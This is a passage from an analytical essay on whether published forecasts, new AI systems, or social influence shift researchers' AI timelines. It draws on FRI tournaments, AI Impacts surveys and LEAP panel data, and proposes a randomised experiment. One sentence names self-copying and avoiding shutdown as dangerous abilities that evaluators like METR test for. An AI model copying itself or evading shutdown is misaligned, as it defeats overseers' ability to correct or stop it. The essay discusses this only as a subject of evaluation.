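Five minutes of reading is a weak test of persuasion. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted four months and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, had four stages of discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce forecasts that both groups could accept.

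Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views". The experts started out more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and remained so.

The tournament may also have influenced participants through its background material on AI risk, which listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of them exactly 5%. One critic suspected that the experts had stayed close to that figure because they had just read it, while the superforecasters were better at resisting it. But the experts may simply have agreed with earlier experts. The organisers could have found out by giving the list to a random half of the participants, which would have been close to the experiment that premise 5 needs.

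### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with fewer people and a single topic, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover). It recruited 11 people who thought this was very unlikely and 11 who thought the risk was high. In what researchers call an adversarial collaboration, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

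| Group | Median hours spent | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts) | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned (11 domain experts) | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group seems to have moved a fifth of the way towards the sceptics, but not all of that movement was due to the sceptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of those said they had done so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. These three would probably have changed their forecasts without the project. The project had no control group, so FRI could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news only by asking people for their reasons.

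Critics object that neither side knew much about AI. If so, neither had much reason to defer to the other, and we can learn little from their stubbornness about how people would respond to a well-informed forecast. The superforecasters' first answers in the tournament support the objection, since they had missed Google's result on MATH. The concerned participants were experts, but they came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community, so they weren't a representative sample of the people who build AI systems.

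FRI considered whether the participants were poorly qualified, hadn't engaged, or had misunderstood each other, and found moderate evidence against all three. Participants put in 25 to 100 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers can also argue that the exercise was useful without any convergence. Ezra Karger says that policy debates need a reference set of probabilities, so that people can at least explain how far they are from it and why.

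Another objection is that FRI chose people because they disagreed, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics replied that it was still informative that they weren't persuaded, because some of them could have found flaws in their reasoning and raised their forecasts by a few points. Discussion also hadn't persuaded the superforecasters in the earlier tournament, which hadn't selected people for scepticism about AI.

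These participants came much closer to the conditions of the agreement theorem than a website's readers do, because they exchanged forecasts and reasons repeatedly in a group small enough for everyone to know who had heard what. If they had started with the same priors and trusted each other, they should have moved much closer together. FRI attributes their failure to do so mostly to different priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, so the same argument was stronger evidence to them than to the sceptics.

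A published timeline would not necessarily have been equally ineffective. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed mainly about what would happen next. The concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. FRI's summary gives forecasts from before and after the discussions only for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether anyone's timeline for HLMI changed.

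### How far a good question could close the gap

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. FRI wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, because the disagreement itself could not be settled until 2100.

In one of FRI's examples of a good crux, a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event by 2030 at 20%. She will lower her forecast to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. The weighted average of these two numbers must be 25%, because if she expected to lower her forecast on average, she should lower it now. At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly this informative or better.

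But the two groups mostly had different questions. The concerned group wanted to see progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies, or AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. The best question for both was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Either answer would bring the groups' views closer, because finding such abilities would worry the sceptics and not finding them would reassure the concerned group.

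For the median pair of participants, FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. If every further question were equally good and independent of the others, it would take 13 of them to halve the gap. Progress in many AI capabilities, which most trackers measure, was a weaker crux than this one. A tracker could therefore settle what AI systems can do while barely reducing this disagreement, though it should be more useful for disagreements about timelines.

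Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. FRI thinks this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. But people may also want to agree with their peers for its own sake (r in Morris and Shin's model), and FRI couldn't separate the two motives.

People in other adversarial collaborations don't often abandon their positions either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either. Some of the last group said they now knew when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, a change that a single probability may not show.

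### People who have yet to make up their minds

The FRI participants had firm views before they started. Newcomers should be easier to persuade, because they have less evidence of their own to weigh against what they hear. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a conversation between two sides and questions from the audience. Attendees became more worried about AI, especially those new to the topic, and more confident in their estimates.

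Afterwards, the 89 people who had completed both surveys gave a median probability of 70% that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. That is far higher than the 20% from FRI's concerned group, but this question was about AI development that nobody restrains, and it covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and Soares is one of the book's authors. Answers given on the way out may reflect how persuasive the evening was, and people could feel differently a month later.

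Unlike in the other studies, everyone at the event heard the same case in the same room and could see the others hearing it, so what the speakers said became common knowledge. Kestin and Soares can't tell whether this mattered, because nobody heard the case alone.

### Seeing forecasts and the outcome together

The clearest convergence comes from a study of biological risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a trial. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, some with language models and the internet and the others with only the internet.

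The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models and 12% of the others to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Three months after the first survey, FRI told the forecasters the results, showed them each other's forecasts and questioned them again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates became noticeably more alike.

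They agreed even more closely about a possible repeat of the trial in 2026. Half of them expected between 6% and 7.5% of the novices with language models to succeed.

This is the closest anyone has come to the missing experiment, but everyone learned the trial's result and other people's forecasts at the same time. Forecasters may have converged because of either or both. To separate the effects, FRI could have shown the result to one random group, the forecasts to a second and both to a third.

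### A decisive experiment

At least one more experiment is under way, or was until recently. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is a registered randomised trial on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, due to end in September 2026. The registration doesn't disclose the design, to keep it from participants. The title suggests that the trial is about what people choose to learn, so it may have little to do with AI researchers' timelines.

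An experiment to test premise 5 would need active AI researchers, such as people who have recently published at the main conferences. It should assign whole laboratories to groups, because colleagues would soon pass a forecast on. The forecast should come from outsiders with a published score, because a survey of AI researchers would tell participants directly what their colleagues think, which would make changes in their beliefs about each other hard to interpret.

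At a meeting of each laboratory, every member would read a page on their own screen. All the pages would include the same summary of what current AI systems can do.

- In the control laboratories, the pages would contain nothing else.
- In the private laboratories, most pages would also contain the forecast and the forecasters' score, but a few wouldn't. The organiser would say, truthfully, that the pages differ.
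- In the public laboratories, every page would contain the forecast and the score, and the organiser would tell everyone so.

Researchers in the private and public laboratories would read the same words in the same setting. The only difference would be what they knew about each other, as when Betty emails Fred and Barney separately or together.

The organisers would ask for timelines before the reading, immediately afterwards, and six months later. Each researcher would give one timeline anonymously and another to be shown to the rest of the laboratory. She would also guess her colleagues' median, and be paid for accuracy, and estimate how many of them had seen the forecast. The organisers should ask for both a probability by a fixed date and a year with a 50% chance, because the two formats gave very different results when Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers to guess each other's forecasts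 about subjective experience in AI.

The table shows what Morris and Shin's model predicts for Ana if her own evidence points to 2030 and the forecast is 2040 and equally precise. It assumes that r is 0.5 and that, if she reads the forecast privately, she thinks none of her colleagues has seen it.

| What the organisers measure | Control | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year Ana gives anonymously | 2030 | 2035 | 2035 |
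| The average year she thinks her colleagues believe | 2030 | 2035 | 2037.5 |
| The year she gives in front of them | 2030 | 2035 | 2036.7 |

If the experiment had only a control group and a public group, it would find that the record moved Ana's stated timeline by 6.7 years, but it couldn't separate the effect of common knowledge from the effect of the forecast itself. Five of those years would have come from reading the forecast as ordinary evidence. Only the comparison between private and public laboratories isolates the other 1.7 years, because people in both see the same forecast but know different things about who else has seen it.

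The model doesn't predict a difference between the anonymous answers in the private and public laboratories. If they do differ, there must be another explanation, such as people trusting a forecast more when somebody announces it to a room. If the public announcement changes nothing, any effect the record has doesn't depend on common knowledge.

An effect of 1.7 years would be hard to detect. If individual researchers' answers typically change by eight years in either direction, the organisers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more people if they recruited whole laboratories, because members of a laboratory influence each other. With eight members per laboratory and a correlation of 0.1 between their changes, the experiment would need about 220 laboratories and 1,800 researchers in total. The 2023 survey of AI authors had more respondents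 than that, but persuading whole laboratories to take part would be much harder than emailing individuals.

The follow-up after six months matters because people who have just read "2040" may give a number close to it and forget it within a week. New AI systems will appear in the meantime, but all three groups will hear about them. Members of the private laboratories will probably talk about what they read, so by then the forecast may be common knowledge there too. The organisers should therefore ask again who has seen it. Otherwise they could find no difference between private and public laboratories and wrongly conclude that the announcement had never mattered.

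## How researchers' timelines have moved, and why

Without an experiment, we can test premise 5, that public records have moved AI timelines, only by looking at when and how the timelines changed. The longest record of their changes comes from surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. AI Impacts has run four of these surveys, and Baobao Zhang led another in 2019. She and her colleagues reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which shares its title with a separate research agenda.

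### Five surveys of AI researchers

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 289 | 2060 | 41 | No figure |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which 21% of the invited authors answered. The 2022 survey's date sometimes appears as 2059 because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the answer as 37 years. The dates for the latest survey, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the survey's results in September 2026, 21 months after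 collecting them, so the newest large survey of AI researchers predates Claude 3.7 Sonnet and everything released since.

The forecast date hardly changed for six years. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the larger shift.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI fell from 37 years away to 24, and the forecast for full automation fell from 142 to 93. The two forecasts are decades apart, but each fell by about 35%. Researchers seem to have decided that everything would come about a third sooner, rather than reconsidered what each event would require. The survey also asked in both years about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and Grace and colleagues found that the forecasts for these moved only one year earlier on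 average. But most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so their forecasts could not fall by nearly as many years.

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 researchers expected full automation of labour to come 69 years later than HLMI. This is puzzling because HLMI covers every task, and occupations consist of tasks, so the automation of every occupation should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts had assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups of respondents can't have differed much.

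Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differed. Before giving a date for full automation, people forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first probably leads people to give a later date. Also, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

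The format of the answer matters too. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others estimated the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers in the second implied 34 years. That difference is larger than the whole drop after ChatGPT. Someone without a firm view may say "20 years" when asked for a date, because it is a round number, and "30%" when asked for the chance within 20 years, because 50% sounds bold. Respondents don't notice the contradiction because each sees only one format.

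Forecasts also depend heavily on the threshold used. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems could automate a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median answer was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years can't correct for a difference in definitions. Zhang's 2019 survey asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. That is a much easier standard than HLMI, but the answer was 2060, the same as for HLMI in 2022. Either researchers were more pessimistic in 2019 than in the years around it, or they paid little attention to the definition. The result also depends on how answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues used a different method from AI Impacts,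 and it changes the first survey's result from 2061 to 2058.

But wording can't explain the drop between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used nearly identical questions and the same two formats in both years. Even respondents given the format that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, sooner than the 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

### The same people, three years apart

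Most surveys question a new set of people each time, but in 2019 Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to an earlier answer to the same question. The group's combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant.

These researchers had good reason to know about the published forecast. They had helped to make it, and AI Impacts says the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. If publicity about AI forecasts tended to shorten timelines, this group's timelines should have shortened.

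But deference to the published date would have been hard to detect in this group, because the published date was 2061 and the group's combined answer was already 2062. If Ana had said 2040 and Ben 2090, and both then gave the published date half the weight, Ana would move to about 2050 and Ben to about 2075. Their average would barely change, but their answers would be much closer together. Zhang and colleagues compare the combined dates, so their comparison can't detect this. Anyone with the 49 pairs of answers could check whether people had moved towards 2061 from both sides.

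New AI systems didn't shorten this group's HLMI timelines either, though they may have changed a narrower forecast. In 2016, researchers gave an AI system a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, the larger sample put that date 25 years earlier, at 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may have been the reason.

### A panel questioned twice

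The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has more recent data on people who answered the same question twice. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked its LEAP panel how much AI would matter by 2040. The panelists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. A technology of the decade, such as credit cards, scores 7, a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8, a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, scores 9, and the rise of humans scores 10.

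| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times barely changed their answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% moved by no more than one point, while 15% (roughly 40 people) went up by more than that and 11% (roughly 29) went down by more than that. If people who moved that far had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen almost a quarter of the time. Judging by the averages, the panel seems to have become somewhat more bullish over the nine months, but a good many members became less so.

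The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved, from 0.36 points to 0.17. FRI had published the first answers in the meantime, so some panelists may have deferred to each other. For instance, if news about AI had raised everyone's answers by 0.3 points, and each group had then moved 0.1 points towards the other, the results would almost exactly match FRI's. But the superforecasters had started lower, so the same news may instead have surprised them more.

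In 2026 FRI also asked when AGI would arrive, but one round of answers can't show whether forecasts have changed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. As with the disputed question about "rapid" progress, panelists had to forecast what most of the panel would later agree on. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, a median year of 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

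People often quote 2050 as the experts' 50% date, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't recognise AGI this century. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of it falling by 2050, makes only 40% by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so their overall chance of AGI passes 50% somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, since it combines medians that may come from different people.)

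Both dates are strangely late compared with the 2042 forecast for HLMI that AI researchers gave at the end of 2024. HLMI covers both physical and office work, and it requires machines to be cheaper than people. Anything that counts as HLMI should nearly always count as FRI's AGI too, so AGI should come first. Because of this difference in definitions, the two groups disagree by more than the gap between their dates.

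In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years, and 19.4% expect it in three to five years. The typical respondent therefore expects it by about 2031. The poll defined AGI only as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which explains some of the difference. The poll was also small and conducted online. 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which is odd given how many expect it so soon.

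### Forecasters who publish their revisions

Some people have published several forecasts, so a change in their dates can't come from a change in who answered. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with others, both moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier dates in the first months of 2026.

Other people who forecast repeatedly have revised their dates in a similar way. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their AGI dates earlier. In 2025, the Metaculus crowd, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei all moved theirs later, while Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in one collection of these forecasts who revised their date moved it earlier. The collection is rough, because the person who compiled it had to judge which definitions of AGI were similar enough to compare, and rounded the forecasts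 to four points in time.

The Metaculus figure is also harder to interpret than the others. Anyone can start or stop forecasting there, so the crowd's date can move even if nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus could show whether people changed their minds by publishing how much the forecasts moved among those who forecast both before and after a given date.

People who lose a bet on AI progress don't always change their timelines. In December 2023, Tamay Besiroglu conceded his public bet against rapid progress, but he was one of the few people in the collection who did not shorten their timelines in 2023 and 2024.

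### Four explanations

There are at least four possible reasons why reported timelines move, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | When timelines should move | Which way | What should happen to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI systems | Soon after people try them or hear about them | Earlier if the systems beat expectations, later if they disappoint | It may shrink or grow, depending on what people think the systems show |
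| Public records | Soon after a forecast, score or measurement comes out | Towards the published figure | It should shrink among readers |
| Social influence | After colleagues or prominent people change their views | Towards the view that is gaining ground | It should shrink within each circle |
| Changes in who answers | Only between surveys of different people | Either way | It may shrink or grow |

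**New systems** are the explanation that best fits the timing. The largest change in ten years of surveys came just after researchers had started using ChatGPT. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic in the field, gives a similar account. Academic researchers became reluctant to speculate about the future after the "AI winters", when the field had lost credibility by overpromising. They remain more cautious than others, according to the paper, but AI systems can already do so much that "not much speculation is needed".

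Researchers can also reach short timelines from their own experience, without reading anyone's forecast. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating from the answers puts human-level performance 19 years away in the typical area, fairly close to the 24 years they gave for HLMI when asked directly.

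But better systems don't always shorten timelines. Timelines stayed flat between 2016 and 2022, even though OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write convincing prose, in 2020. In 2025, AI companies released better models every few months, and most of the forecasters who revised their dates moved them later. This makes sense if people compare new systems with what they had expected. Someone who expects a large improvement and sees a moderate one should lengthen her timeline.

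ChatGPT may have affected researchers' timelines more than GPT-3 did because its use was common knowledge. In 2020, a researcher might have read the GPT-3 paper without knowing whether her colleagues had. By 2023, nearly all researchers had used ChatGPT and knew that their colleagues had too. If common knowledge of AI progress matters, a popular product probably creates more of it than any forecast has.

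**Public records** are a poor explanation for the direction of the change. Survey respondents were most likely to see the survey's own past results, because AI Impacts links to them in its invitations. In 2023, researchers who deferred to the last published date would have moved towards 2059, but the actual answer was 2047. If they gave the old date a quarter of the weight, their own evidence must have pointed to about 2043, and the record would have made the drop four years smaller.

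The events of 2025 are another problem for this explanation. METR published its chart of time horizons that March, and *AI 2027* came out in April. Both encouraged people to expect powerful AI soon, and professional AI forecasters almost certainly saw them. Yet most of the forecasters who revised their dates that year moved them later. A scenario can lead readers to move their dates later if they compare it with actual events, and the AI Futures Project found that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. But in that case the readers were responding to the gap between the forecast and actual AI progress, so neither alone explains the change.

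Records probably had more influence in a few cases. Jacob Steinhardt changed his mind after reading a set of forecasts, though no AI system had improved in the meantime. METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026 seems to have changed the minds of many people who had discounted the companies' own statements. In both cases, attentive readers got new information.

Social influence is easy to find among forecasters. The person who compiled the collection of revised forecasts said that seeing which way others were moving was a reason to update too. Matthew Barnett had given a similar reason in 2022. These people read each other's posts and often know each other, so one person's revision can easily prompt several more. When everyone who revises a date in the same four months moves it the same way, they may be responding to the same models, to each other, or to both.

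It is harder to tell how much this affected the thousands of researchers in the surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide attention, and governments began to discuss regulation. If researchers had simply adopted the letter writers' outlook, their other views should have changed too. AI Impacts asks how likely it is that AI systems that do nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, a view common among people with short timelines. The median answer was "even chance" in both years. Researchers moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years earlier without changing their minds about what would follow it, which suggests that they were thinking about what AI could do rather than adopting fashionable beliefs. Social pressure could still have affected the date alone.

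Changes in who answers a survey can move its forecast date a long way. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues found that the conference people had attended significantly affected every forecast. People at a conference on human-level AI expected faster progress, and were less uncertain, than people at the two general conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts started inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so the 13-year drop might have come from the new respondents. Grace and colleagues found, however, that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

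A change in the mix of countries can't explain the drop either. Zhang and colleagues found that people with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people with one from North America. Suppose the North American-educated group averages 40 years and the Asian-educated group 20. The Asian-educated share of respondents would have to rise from 15% to 80% in little more than a year to bring the overall average down from 37 years to 24.

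The response rate is more worrying. It fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and a lower response rate can increase that bias. On the other hand, Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts gets its addresses from. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that those in academia were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the companies. If company researchers also expect HLMI sooner, the field's actual forecast in 2024 was earlier than 2042.

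### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Researchers' timelines have not converged after ten years of public records. The 2023 survey estimated the field's combined forecast more precisely than the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to convergence in predictions. This counts against a strong version of premise 5, in which researchers increasingly agree with the published dates.

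Some of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines seems to come from definitions and wording. In the 2024 survey, the dates forecast for HLMI and the full automation of labour were 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the survey team is unsure why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording may be part of the reason. Two journalists who each quoted one of these dates could make the same group of researchers look divided. The 2031 date implied by the Cybernews poll and LEAP's 2050 also refer to different events and come from different groups of people.

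But people disagree widely even when they answer the same question. Sarma and colleagues report that, in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. These are mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and there is little room to argue about what counts as solving one. The respondents to the HLMI question also all read the same definition, but their answers ranged over many decades. Some may have understood it differently, but nobody has measured how often.

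Even if people all accepted the same measurements, they would still disagree about how much those measurements should change their timelines. In its pilot with FRI, METR asked forecasters to assume that hypothetical test results were true and say what would follow. This removed any disagreement about what AI systems could do, but the forecasters still differed over whether systems that could automate AI research would transform the economy.

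Definitions and wording may therefore explain much of the gap between surveys' headline dates, but probably only a small part of the disagreement among people who answer the same question. If each person keeps the same definition, they also can't explain why people move in opposite directions. Over nine months, about 40 LEAP panelists raised their forecasts by more than a point and about 29 lowered theirs by more than a point, using the same scale both times.

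### Data that could separate the causes

Some of the evidence that could separate these explanations already exists. AI Impacts asks respondents how much they have thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The answers range from "very little", for people who can't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal". People who answer "very little" have almost certainly never read *AI 2027* or looked up a forecast on Metaculus, but they have probably used ChatGPT.

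If published forecasts caused the 13-year drop, the drop should be much larger among people who follow the subject. Suppose the expected date moved from 2060 to 2050 among those who had thought very little about the subject, and from 2060 to 2043 among those who had thought about it a great deal. Published forecasts could then explain at most seven of the second group's 17 years, because the first group moved ten years without them. They might explain less, since people who follow the subject also tend to try new systems earlier. If the drop was the same size in both groups, published forecasts are very unlikely to have been its main cause.

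AI Impacts could also repeat Zhang's comparison with a much larger group. It has invited authors from overlapping sets of conferences in three successive rounds, so hundreds of people may have answered more than once. If it can still match their answers, it could measure how far the same people moved after ChatGPT, and whether those furthest from the last published date moved the most. Some would move closer to that date anyway, because people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time. In the next round, AI Impacts could omit the link to past results from a random half of the invitations. This would cost almost nothing and would be the first experiment on whether a published timeline changes AI researchers' own timelines.

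FRI asks LEAP panelists to explain their forecasts in writing. Someone could take the panelists whose answers moved by more than a point and count how many mention a system they had used, a benchmark score, a published forecast or a colleague's opinion. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and an expert might rather cite a chart than admit to following a friend. A mention of METR's chart would also be ambiguous, because the chart measures the systems themselves. But if almost nobody mentioned a published forecast, it would be hard to argue that forecasts had mattered much.

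Publication dates allow a cleaner comparison. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March, and METR publishes its time horizon on 1 May. People who change their forecasts in early March are responding to the model or to the company's claims about it. If they change them again in early May, when no company has released anything important, METR's measurement is the most likely cause. Metaculus records the time of every forecast, so researchers could test this over dozens of releases. Forecasts should move only when METR's figure is a surprise, because people who have used the model for two months may already have guessed it.

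A record's contribution to a forecast is easiest to trace when the forecaster uses an explicit model. *TasteVal* (2026) introduces a test of research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, above the human expert baseline. The paper then puts this result into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming that the test reflects real AI research and that the recent trend will continue. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Nothing else in the model changed, so the entire 1.6-year shift comes from the new measurement. The paper calls the substitution naive, and the project's forecasters may give the result less weight. If they publish a new date, anyone can rerun the model without the test to see how much of the revision depends on it.
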